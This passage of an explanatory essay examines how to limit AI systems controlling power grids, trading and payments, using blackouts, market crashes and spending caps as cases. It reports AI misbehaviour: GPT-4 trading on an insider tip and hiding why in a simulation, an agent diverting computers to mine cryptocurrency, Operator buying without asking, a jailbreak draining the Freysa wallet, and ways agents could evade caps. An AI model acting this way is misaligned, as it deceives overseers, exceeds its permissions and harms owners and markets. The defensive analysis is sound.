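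Meanwhile, three major power lines touched overgrown trees and tripped. Neighbouring companies phoned to ask about the lines, but FirstEnergy's operators trusted their outdated information and discounted the calls. More than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect the alarm system, according to *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) by NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids.

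By about 15:46 the only remedy left was to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and it may already have been too late for that. No one did this, and another major line failed at 16:06. Within minutes the blackout had spread across the Northeast.

The operators had more than an hour, which was plenty of time to act, but they didn't have an accurate picture of the grid. If an AI system had needed their approval that afternoon, they would have judged its requests using the same outdated screens.

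An AI alarm tool might have helped, for example by flagging the lack of alarms as suspicious when neighbours were reporting tripped lines. But if the tool froze, operators who read only its summaries could assume that the grid was fine. A simple, separate program should therefore send the tool a test alarm every minute or so and warn the operators if that alarm does not appear. NERC's standards now require a warning when the alarm software fails.

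The Task Force also recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation when they cut power to customers under approved guidelines. Operators who expect to be blamed for a small blackout may delay until they can no longer prevent a large one.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Excessive voltage caused Spain and Portugal to lose power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, and operators had almost no time to respond. Generators can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, and so can shunt reactors, which are large coils connected to the grid. As the voltage rose, generators disconnected to avoid damage. Each disconnection reduced the amount of reactive power being absorbed, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected.

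The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, gives the sequence to the second. At 12:32:57, a failure near Granada disconnected 355 MW of generation. About 20 seconds later, the grid lost another 727 MW near Badajoz and, a second later, 928 MW in several provinces. Within 24 seconds of the first failure, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

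Some of Spain's shunt reactors could have helped, but staff had to switch them by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of their capacity was connected, and staff had no time to connect the rest. According to POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, operators had disconnected some of them only minutes earlier, when the voltage was low.

POWER Magazine reports that the panel recommended switching the reactors automatically. *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (Enlit, 2026) describes a softer recommendation, that grid companies should analyse such situations in detail and consider a common European approach. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), argued that its reactors had worked correctly and could not make up for generators that had failed to control voltage as the rules required. The two sides disagree about who should have provided the fast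 control, but neither thinks that operators could have provided it by hand.

Automation did not keep the grid running either. Both countries had automatic schemes that cut off customers in an emergency. These worked as intended, but engineers had designed them mainly for a shortage of generation. When customers are cut off, the lines carry less power, which tends to push the voltage up.

Requiring a person's approval would have been useless in those 24 seconds. People could have helped beforehand by setting the voltages at which generators disconnect and by checking that plants provided the control they had promised. In the half hour before the collapse, Spanish and French operators calmed swings in power and voltage, but their measures also raised the voltage. Software that simulated the side effects of each step before an operator took it could be valuable, and it would need no authority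 over the grid. Switching a reactor when the voltage passes a set level needs automation, but a fixed rule may be enough.

### Water gives people more time

Water companies can store water and direct it with valves, while electricity divides among all available lines. If a town's tanks hold six hours' supply and an AI system wrongly stops every pump, the taps keep running while someone drives to the pumping station. Requiring approval before the system stops a pump therefore does little harm.

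The chemicals are more dangerous because an AI system that adds too much chlorine can harm people who drink the water before a laboratory finds the mistake. One protection is to install a dosing pump too small to deliver a harmful amount even at full speed. This limit works like an interlock but has no software that an AI system could change.

### What the guidance asks of operators

The guidance from CISA and its partners, which include agencies in Australia, Britain and Germany, covers all operational technology, the computers and devices that run physical plant. It sets out four principles in this order:

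1. Understand AI. Staff should learn how models fail, including how they become less accurate as the plant changes. Language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".
2. Decide whether the plant needs AI at all. If simpler technology would do, the operator should prefer it. Otherwise the operator should ask suppliers where their products contain AI and how to turn it off, and should send data out to the AI system rather than give it a permanent connection into the plant.
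3. Set up governance and testing. Someone must be responsible for each part of the system, and tests should start on equipment that does not serve customers. The operator should also decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before the plant goes back to other controls.
4. Build in oversight and ways to fail safely. The operator should list every AI component, log its actions under an identity of its own, set safe limits and plan how to bypass it.

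CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and warns that problems can grow before operators notice them. This voluntary guidance is sensible but vague. It does not define how much control is too much, and its worked examples cover a model that only predicts when a machine will need maintenance. The International Society of Automation (2025) has proposed that regulators adopt "bright-line criteria" for AI in critical infrastructure, which would leave less to each company's judgement.

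NERC's mandatory standards mostly govern how companies run the grid, whatever tools they use, so a company that installs an AI system must still meet them. It must have certified operators on duty, who check at least every half hour whether the grid is within its limits and could survive the loss of a major line or power plant. It also needs a plan for losing its control centre and another for restarting the grid after a blackout.

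NERC's own work on AI is less binding. It includes a white paper on machine learning in real-time operations, which the American Public Power Association summarises. In March 2026, NERC's regional body in Texas, Texas RE (2026), still described AI as something that "supports human decisions". NERC's latest proposal, in November 2026, concerns data centres as large users of electricity, which is a separate issue from how much a model may control (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

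### A generator with fixed limits

A utility can choose the numerical limits that CISA leaves unspecified. For example, it might let an AI system set the output of one gas-fired plant between 300 and 450 MW and change it by at most 10 MW a minute. An interlock, here a small separate controller, enforces both limits. If the AI system sends a command for 600 MW, the interlock raises output to 450 MW at no more than 10 MW a minute and holds it there.

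Now suppose the AI system starts cutting output when it should not, and an operator notices after five minutes. The error is

10 MW per minute × 5 minutes = 50 MW.

Grids usually keep enough spare capacity to replace their largest single source of power. If this grid holds 1,500 MW in reserve, a 50 MW mistake uses about 3% of it. The Task Force calculated that a change of 1,000 MW moved the frequency of the eastern North American grid by about 0.031 hertz. At that rate, 50 MW would move it by less than 0.002 hertz, too little to notice among ordinary variations.

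Five minutes may be optimistic, given how long FirstEnergy's operators went without knowing their alarms had failed. But even if nobody notices for an hour, the plant's output can change by at most 150 MW, the full width of its range. The range limit therefore caps the damage if people don't act in the time the speed limit gives them.

Both limits work whether the AI system has an unintended aim, has misread a sensor or is following an intruder's commands. They fail if the system can change the interlock's settings, so any change should require a physical key and two people. The interlock also won't block a harmful command that falls within its limits. On a day when the nearest line is almost at capacity, even 50 MW in the wrong direction might overload it, so the utility should set the limits with such a day in mind.

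### One model steering a hundred plants

The same limits give much less protection if one model steers a hundred such plants and makes the same mistake at all of them.

| Time before anyone notices | Largest error at one plant | Largest error at a hundred plants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10 MW | 1,000 MW |
| 5 minutes | 50 MW | 5,000 MW |
| 15 minutes or more | 150 MW | 15,000 MW |

The 1,500 MW reserve is used up after 90 seconds, although no plant has exceeded its own limits. By the Task Force's figure, an error of 5,000 MW would move the frequency of the eastern grid by about 0.16 hertz. A grid that large might keep running if no lines overloaded. On a grid a tenth of the size, the frequency would change roughly ten times as much, enough to make automatic equipment cut off customers. Automatic generation control would normally correct the error by adjusting other plants, but it can't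 if it depends on the same hundred plants.

The utility therefore needs a limit on the total as well. To keep the error within the reserve,

number of plants × MW per minute at each × minutes to notice ≤ reserve.

If each plant's output can change by 10 MW a minute and operators take five minutes to notice a problem, one model could steer at most 30 plants. It could steer all hundred if a shared interlock limited their combined change to 300 MW a minute. The real limit should be lower, because a large plant might fail at the same time and the grid would need the reserve to replace its output.

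When a large plant fails, many others need to raise their output quickly, and the shared limit would hold them back. The utility could leave that emergency response to the existing automatic controls, or let an operator lift the limit for increases in output.

A shared limit is harder to arrange when the plants belong to different companies that have bought the same model, because only a grid operator or regulator can count how many plants depend on it. Something similar happened in Spain with much simpler devices. According to POWER Magazine, data from two manufacturers showed rooftop solar systems switching themselves off as the voltage rose. Each system was tiny, and grid companies could neither see nor control most of them, but together they made the power shortage worse.

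### Keeping a manual fallback usable

All these limits depend on someone being able to run the plants after an operator switches off the AI system. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. In September 2026, Utility Dive reported that an audit in New York had identified utilities' "growing dependency" on AI as a risk.

The fallback should usually be older automation rather than a person at every control, because no team could adjust a hundred plants by hand every few seconds. In 2003 FirstEnergy lost its automatic generation control twice, for about 15 minutes each time, and the Task Force found no sign that this affected the blackout. The older software has to stay installed and up to date, but a company that has paid for a better system will be tempted to stop maintaining the old one.

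People also need to practice restarting the grid, and the equipment needs testing. After the Iberian blackout, attempts to restart the grid locally were unsuccessful in several regions, including Galicia, and some voice links between companies failed. The expert panel recommended realistic tests every three years of whether plants can start without outside power, joint exercises at least that often, and voice links that work for 24 hours without the public telephone network. An AI system that runs on a distant company's servers might be unreachable during a blackout, so the restart plan should not depend on it.

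Three years is too long between exercises for operators who work with AI every day. They could run one shift a month without it, starting on mild days when a mistake would do little harm, and practise emergencies on a simulator. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound of a machine. Shifts without AI will waste some fuel if the AI system is the better controller, and they carry a small risk.

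Each drill should measure how many minutes pass between switching off the AI system and having the plants under steady control. If that takes 20 minutes and the neighbouring lines overload after 10, the fallback is too slow. The utility should then narrow the AI system's limits until the staff can take over in time.

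## Limiting and stopping automated trading

Computers place most orders on the big stock exchanges without a person approving each one. People choose a strategy and its settings, and a program decides what to buy or sell, at what price and when, sometimes within millionths of a second. Grid operators may have minutes to take over from a faulty controller, but a trading program can ruin its owner in that time. Exchanges, brokers and regulators have therefore had decades of practice in limiting programs that already have authority to trade.

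People gave trading programs this authority for good reasons. Programs that quote prices all day have made trading cheaper, and relying on human traders does not guarantee a calm market. People still handled most trades on 19 October 1987, when American share prices fell by more than a fifth, although computerised selling made the fall worse.

### Five kinds of control

| Control | Who triggers it | How fast it works | What it can miss |
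|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade check on price and size | The broker's software | Before the order reaches the exchange | Thousands of small orders that each look normal |
| Position limit | The firm's or broker's software | At once if it can block orders, otherwise after the trade | The same bet spread over many firms |
| Kill switch | Staff at the firm, its broker or the exchange, and sometimes software | Usually within seconds of the command | Positions the firm already holds |
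| Trading halt in one share or contract | The exchange's software or officials | Within seconds of a sudden price move | Trouble in linked markets |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | Software, when a share index falls far enough | As soon as the index crosses the threshold | Crashes in single shares, and falls spread over several days |

A pre-trade check rejects an order that is too large or too far from the current price. American brokers have had to run such checks since 2011. The checks are weaker if a person can click past them. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but entered an order for $444 billion. British regulators found that the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the trader overrode a pop-up containing 711 warnings. The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest.

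A position limit caps the total a firm may hold, so it can stop a program from building up a huge stake through small orders. A kill switch cancels a firm's waiting orders and blocks new ones, but it does not undo completed trades.

Exchanges also pause trading in a single company's shares when the price rises or falls sharply. For large American companies, a five-minute pause usually begins after the price has stayed for 15 seconds at a limit 5% above or below its recent average.

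Market-wide circuit breakers in the United States depend on falls in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies. A fall of 7% from the previous day's close stops share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15. Neither halt applies after 15:25, shortly before the market closes. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day, whatever the time. The 7% breaker stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread.

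### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

In a joint report, America's Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced the crash to a nervous market and one badly configured selling program. At 14:32 New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. It had set its program to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

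High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In the four and a half minutes after 14:41, the price fell by more than 5%. At 14:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price soon began to recover.

The pause did not cover individual shares. Many firms' trading systems had stopped automatically so that staff could check what was happening. Each stop was a sensible precaution, but together the stops left very few buyers. Between 14:40 and 15:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at least 60% above or below their prices moments earlier. Some shares sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

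The market-wide circuit breakers did not trip because they then required a 10% fall. The S&P 500 fell as far as about 8.6% below its previous close, so today's 7% breaker would have stopped trading.

Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, was also manipulating the market that day. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders. How much his spoofing contributed to the crash is disputed, but no circuit breaker could have distinguished his orders from honest selling.

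### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a failed software update. According to the SEC's order against the firm, a technician had copied new code to only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, a reused setting activated an old function that kept sending orders because it did not count those already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to some 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

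Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not act on them. Once trading went wrong, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began to malfunction in the same way.

The account where the unwanted positions built up had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected this limit to anything that could block orders. The amount at stake when a person finally stops a program is roughly

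speed of trading × (time to notice + time to decide + time for the switch to work).

Knight built up $6.65 billion of positions in 45 minutes, or about $148 million a minute on average. At that rate it would have passed its $2 million limit in less than a second. Even if someone had stopped all trading within one minute, Knight would still have held about 74 times its limit. Only software can keep the loss small in that first minute. People are more useful beforehand, when they set the limit and check that it works, and afterwards, when they decide how to sell the unwanted shares.

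### AI agents in trading in 2026

Most trading programs follow strategies that people designed, but an AI agent might devise its own. So far, few firms let an agent do this with much money. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports that the committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, saw little evidence of advanced AI in core trading and investment. Firms thought that such systems were too hard to interpret and predict. Traders interviewed for St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026) were still sceptical in November.

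Agents with narrower powers are already common across finance. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) cites a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October. About 80% of respondents used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy. Only 2% had given agents broad autonomy.

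In the 30 June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, expected this to change quickly. Breeden warned that agents could worsen a crisis if they all responded in the same way to the same trigger, especially if their objectives had drifted from the original ones, and called it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes. The Knight case supports this view, since nobody could have approved 4 million trades in 45 minutes. But a person can still approve a strategy and its limits before an agent starts trading.

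Breeden raised several options for research:

- testing whether markets that contain AI agents are resilient enough
- building public policy goals into the agents' own objectives
- creating guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

Public policy goals built into a trading agent would be the least dependable protection. A misaligned agent might never have learned them, and someone trying to manipulate the market would leave them out. A guardrail run by the exchange is more dependable because it doesn't rely on the agent or its owner.

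The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, described AI agents as increasingly sophisticated and said recent incidents had shown how hard they are to align and control, both individually and in groups. The committee considered their use in systemically important functions still limited, according to Business Quarter, but wanted safeguards to develop as agents gain authority. It also warned that agents could strain markets even if each one worked as intended.

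Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave one reason that month: traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data may respond to news in similar ways, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

### What a kill switch could break

The headline of Popowicz (2026) is *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, but the words of Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, are less specific as quoted in *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* (Ingham, 2026). He called for rigorous testing of models before and after release to ensure that "intervention is both possible and effective". He was referring to the most advanced AI models in general, not trading systems.

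Stopping a system can also cause harm. The Bank of England's AI Consortium brings together regulators, financial firms and outside experts. In February, some members warned that shutting off a system with a kill switch might impede payments across the financial system (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). They also discussed whether agents might act too fast for existing kill switches and circuit breakers.

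A kill switch with several settings would lower the first risk. One setting could stop an agent from taking on new positions while still letting the firm make payments and sell what it holds. The firm would need to rehearse using the switch with its payment systems connected, because a switch that works when tested alone may still cut off something else.

A switch that one firm can use without causing other harm could be dangerous if hundreds of firms used it together, as the disappearance of buyers in 2010 showed. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members at the June meeting suggested supervisors ask whether the wider system can observe, test and contain agents' behaviour, as well as whether each firm can use agents safely.

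*Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) proposes dividing markets into segments to preserve a human fallback. Brunnermeier, an economist at Princeton, fears that AI agents will learn to predict people while people cannot understand the agents, so nobody could detect a misaligned one. A market for human traders would be a useful fallback only if enough of them traded there in normal times to set reliable prices.

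### Experiments with AI traders

Several experiments suggest that learning programs can collude without anyone telling them to. In a 2020 study by the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues, simple programs learned by trial and error to set prices for competing products. The programs could not communicate, yet they earned about 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. If one cut its price, its rival did too for a while, and then both gradually returned to high prices.

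Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found something similar in a simulated financial market. Their programs had better information about an asset's value than other traders did, and learned to use it less aggressively than competition would normally force them to. When there was little random trading, the programs maintained this restraint by punishing any program that traded too aggressively. When there was a lot, each program learned from a few unlucky losses to avoid aggressive trades, so the programs made cartel-like profits without any threat of punishment. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes later Wharton research showing how informed AI speculators could coordinate to exploit investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall.

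The evidence on herding is mixed. In 2025 the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated a classic experiment using language models instead of people. Each model received a private hint about an asset's value and saw what earlier traders had done. The models relied mostly on their own hints and herded less than people had, although instructions to maximise profit could make them herd. The experiment does not settle Barr's worry, because its traders had different information, whereas in a real crisis thousands of copies of one model may read the same news.

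Zheng (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained three kinds of trading agent and ran a pilot on hourly prices for three cryptocurrencies. Agents that followed the crowd caused the most frequent but shortest periods of market stress, while manipulators caused the fewest but longest. A limit based only on sudden price swings might therefore catch the crowd-followers and miss the manipulators. Zheng rewarded the manipulators for manipulating, so the pilot does not show that an ordinary profit-seeking agent would learn to manipulate.

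The Bank is now running its own simulations with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

### Malfunction, manipulation and misalignment

Knight's program malfunctioned, and Sarao's spoofing was misuse. The closest evidence for misalignment comes from a simulation. In 2023, Apollo Research had GPT-4 manage a portfolio under pressure to make money and gave it an illegal insider tip. GPT-4 traded on the tip in about three-quarters of the runs and usually hid the reason from its manager. Newer models may behave differently.

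In the speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Financial Policy Committee member Hall (2024) raised the more dangerous possibility that a trading network might learn that amplifying a shock is profitable, according to a summary by Regulation Tomorrow (2024). *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Hall warned again that AI trading agents might collude and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers.

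| Control | Malfunction | Manipulator | Misaligned trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade check | Stops absurd orders | Misses orders that look normal | Misses orders that look normal |
| Position limit that blocks orders | Caps the damage | Caps it, unless the person uses several brokers | Caps it, unless several agents act together |
| Kill switch held by the firm | Works once staff notice | Fails if the manipulator controls it | Works if staff notice and the agent cannot bypass it |
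| Kill switch held by the broker or exchange | Works once they notice | Works once they notice | Works once they notice |
| Halt or circuit breaker | Slows a sudden crash | Slows it, but the person may profit from the halt | Slows it, but the agent may profit from the halt |

Position limits and a kill switch outside the firm are the most useful controls against all three. They need to run on computers that neither the trader nor the AI system can change. Even then, a position limit only caps the damage, and a kill switch does nothing until someone notices a problem.

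Collusion is the hardest case, because programs can keep prices unfair for months without breaching a limit. Regulators would have to look for suspicious patterns across firms. The law may not help much either. A spoofing case in the United States depends on proving that the trader intended to cancel the orders, and a firm whose program learned to spoof by itself could say that nobody had that intent.

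European and British rules require firms to record which algorithm made each trading decision, so supervisors can often trace a bad order to one program. But the records do not show whether twenty firms' programs rely on the same AI model. Without that information, supervisors cannot limit herding by capping the total trading that one model controls.

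## Controlling how much money an AI agent can move

Most AI agents that handle money will pay invoices, order supplies and move savings rather than trade on an exchange. A limit on their spending works much like a trading firm's position limit, because it applies whatever the reason for a bad decision.

### Why money matters for catastrophe

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same few means, including acquiring more resources. If one system's only goal is to play better chess and another's is to prove theorems, neither has money as a final goal, but both could do better with money to rent more computers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that a wide range of final goals share some intermediate ones. If that is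 right, people can expect a capable misaligned system to seek resources even when they don't know its final goal.

An AI system can also use money to buy labour and services. It could pay a contractor who has access to a power station's controls if it has none itself, or order work from a laboratory if it cannot handle chemicals.

Some philosophers doubt the thesis. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were picked at random. Gallow found that such an agent would tend to make choices that leave less to chance, protect its current desires and keep more choices open later, but would have no general tendency to acquire resources. Christian Tarsney argued in 2025 that the thesis contains some truth but may predict little, because it is often impossible to tell which option gives an agent more power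 without knowing its goals. Tarsney thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-total power.

This criticism applies less to money than to most resources, since money mainly provides more choices later. But earning it takes time and can attract attention, so an agent with a small task and a short deadline would often do best to ignore it. Experiments can partly answer whether real systems seek resources. Researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an agent called ROME, while in training, diverted some of their computers to mining cryptocurrency, which its task did not call for. This is one incident, and it doesn't show whether the agent had anything like a plan for the money.

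A spending limit is useful even if the thesis is wrong. Suppose an agent may spend $500 a day. If it misreads an order for 10 boxes of paper as 10,000, the limit blocks the payment. If a criminal hijacks it by hiding instructions in a web page it reads, the criminal gets at most $500 a day.

A mistaken order below the cap usually goes to a real shop, which may give a refund. A thief who hijacks the agent will choose a payee who won't, and will take the full $500 every day until somebody notices. A list of approved payees therefore adds much more protection against hijacking than against error.

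### From read-only access to the agent's own wallet

| Form of access | What the agent can do alone | What an error or hijacking can cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | See balances and past payments | Nothing directly | Leaked data helps fraudsters |
| Proposal with human approval | Prepare a payment | Whatever a person wrongly approves | A busy person may not check |
| Capped virtual card with approved payees | Pay listed sellers | The cap | A thief can buy goods to resell |
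| Account with set permissions | Hold, receive and send money within rules | As much as the rules allow | Loose or badly written rules |
| Wallet the agent controls | Send money to anyone | Everything in the wallet | Usually nobody can block or reverse a payment |

Read-only access normally expires, so that the customer must reconsider who sees the account. An agent can defeat this safeguard. FDX (2026), a body that sets standards for sharing financial data, gives the example of a customer who connects a budgeting app to a bank account and lets an AI assistant manage the connection. The assistant renews the access each time it expires, for several years.

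Requiring a person to approve each payment works only if something other than the agent enforces the rule. In February 2025 the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent, to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery and fees, with a card stored in his grocery account. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask before buying anything, and conceded that this safeguard had failed. If a bank had held the payment until Fowler confirmed it, Operator could not have completed the purchase on its own. However, people who receive dozens of approval requests tend to stop reading them.

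A virtual card is a card number that a bank issues for a particular purpose, with its own spending limit. The bank can also restrict it to certain sellers. A hijacked agent can still buy gift cards from an approved shop, so the owner should block gift cards separately. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase, and that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper had authorised.

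In September 2026, Ant International, a Singapore payments company, began offering businesses an account that an AI agent can hold. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that Ant verifies which agent is using the account and watches its activity as it happens, and that the business can intervene. Ant covers all losses when a malicious prompt tricks an agent or the agent misreads an instruction, so it has a strong reason to keep its controls strict. However, the guarantee protects only the account's owner. If a misaligned agent spent the money on computers for its own purposes, it could harm people who have no contract with Ant.

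Agents can also use Ant's system to pay each other as little as $0.000001. At that size, an agent would need 500 million payments to spend $500, so only a cap on total spending would be useful.

A cryptocurrency wallet gives the agent the most freedom, because whoever holds its secret key can send the money. The agent's refusal to pay is then the only safeguard. In November 2024 the developers of an agent called Freysa told it never to release the money in its wallet, and charged people for each attempt to persuade it. The 482nd attempt succeeded by redefining the agent's payment function as one for receiving money, and the sender collected about $47,000.

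A note by the IMF divides a payment into intention, authorisation and settlement, and proposes keeping the agent's decisions separate from their execution. An agent could choose the seller and the price, while a simple program that it cannot change acts as an interlock, checking the amount and the payee.

### Why American banks restricted agents

By October 2026 several large American banks had decided to give outside AI agents read-only access at most. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citigroup does not let these agents log into customers' accounts or make transactions. Customers can still share account data with certain approved companies. Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments the agents authorise, and it wants a person to approve any money leaving an account. JPMorgan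 Chase is blocking agents until it has built tools to protect its customers, and warns that there could be thousands of "rogue agents".

Banks have security problems. Customers give agents their bank passwords, so an agent's login looks like an ordinary one. In *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, unnamed sources describe agents inside customers' accounts, some of which appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. But the same sources say many banks cannot tell whether a user directed an agent's activity, so those banks can't be sure it was independent. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson denied that the firm had observed any rogue agents on its platforms.

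The banks also have a commercial motive. American current accounts pay an average of 0.1% interest, and an agent could move spare cash to accounts that pay 3.3% to 5%. Albu cites a calculation by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings.

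The payments a bank blocks could help show whether it is trying to prevent fraud or keep deposits. Moving money to the customer's own savings account elsewhere carries little risk of theft, provided the bank has verified that account, but the bank loses a cheap source of funds. Buying goods from an unfamiliar website is much riskier for the customer and costs the bank almost nothing. A bank worried only about fraud would therefore be stricter about the purchase than the transfer.

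That test is imperfect, since a sudden movement of deposits can also endanger a bank. If agents moved a tenth of the $1.6 trillion in a week, the three banks would have to replace $160 billion of funding. Regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, according to Albu. A limit on how fast agents can move deposits would address the danger to banks without permanently trapping customers' money.

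JPMorganChase is also preparing to use more agents of its own. In comments published by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, the bank lists the controls it is developing for them. These include giving each agent a defined identity and authority, limiting its access to what its task requires, and providing ways for people to override it. An outside agent that met the same conditions would deserve similar treatment.

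### The Mills Review and delegated authority

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to study how AI could change consumer finance. His report, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), describes five roles for a person: operating the AI as a tool, collaborating with it, taking its advice, approving the actions it prepares, and observing while it acts within agreed limits. Spending caps matter most in the last role because nobody checks each payment beforehand.

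The Mills Review found that British rules are not ready for AI agents that make payments. Britain has no registry of companies that operate AI agents and does not define an agent's identity, so a bank has no standard way to tell an agent from an impostor or to check what its user allowed when it tries to make a payment. The rules on sharing bank data require a person to click "approve", which does not suit an agent that may act weeks after receiving its instructions.

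In China, Alipay's system already processed 120 million transactions started by AI agents in one week in February 2026, according to the review.

The review recommends that the FCA define what an agent needs before it can act for a consumer. One requirement would be a mandate that firms can verify, stating what the agent may do, its limits and how the customer can revoke the mandate. The review's preferred route is to develop these standards through Open Finance, an existing project for sharing financial data between firms, but AI agents may spread before the standards are ready. A separate protocol for agents might be quicker, and the FCA could pursue both.

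The FCA has since said it will develop a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). The FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, announced the plan in an October speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026).

In November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out what it expects of firms in the meantime. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA asks firms to consider whether to accept payments that an agent orders or that come from a wallet the agent controls. Firms should also work out how to recognise an agent and establish what its user has allowed. These are sensible questions, but the FCA leaves each firm to answer them and sets no cap on how much an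 agent can move.

### When a $500 cap allows $5 million a day

A cap of $500 a day seems small. But software is easy to copy, and

largest daily spending = cap per agent × number of agents.

If one owner runs 10,000 copies of an AI agent, each with a $500 daily cap, together they can move $5 million a day, or $35 million if nobody notices for a week. If renting an advanced AI chip costs $3 an hour, or $72 a day, one copy could rent about seven chips and all the copies together about 69,000.

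The cap therefore has to bind the owner. Suppose the bank also limits all of one owner's agents to $2,000 a day between them.

| Agents and owners | Daily maximum with a $500 cap per agent | Daily maximum with a $2,000 cap per owner as well |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, one owner | $500 | $500 |
| 100 agents, one owner | $50,000 | $2,000 |
| 10,000 agents, one owner | $5 million | $2,000 |
| 10,000 agents, each with a different owner | $5 million | $5 million |

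The owner's cap makes no difference in the last row. A single flaw in a popular assistant could let a criminal hijack thousands of customers' agents at once, while each agent stays below both its own cap and its owner's. The payment network or the assistant's developer would also need to limit the total across all the agents, or at least have an alarm for when many of them start paying the same new recipient.

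An owner could also open accounts at ten banks and get ten times the limit, or set up companies to hold more accounts. Banks would need to know who ultimately owns each agent and, for larger sums, share their totals. Some tools for identifying agents are being developed. GLEIF (2026), the foundation behind the international system of company identity codes, proposes digital credentials that prove an agent's identity, its authority and the organisation behind it. TechNode's *Ant International, Visa and Mastercard develop Know-Your-Agent framework for AI payments* (2026) reports that the three companies have begun work on a shared framework. Identifying agents does not by itself limit how much money they can move, but without it a bank cannot tell that 10,000 agents belong to one person.

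A criminal who owns an agent would set a high limit, so the bank or the law has to set the maximum. Sharing the totals would give banks more information about their customers' spending. Requiring this sharing only above a fairly high threshold would exempt most households.

### Ways around a cap

An agent can create a new cryptocurrency wallet in a moment without a bank's approval. A cap at the owner's bank still limits how much of the owner's money reaches that wallet, but it doesn't limit what the agent does with money from elsewhere. Exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money can check identities, and the companies behind some dollar-linked tokens can freeze those tokens. Neither measure helps when a seller of computing power accepts other cryptocurrencies directly.

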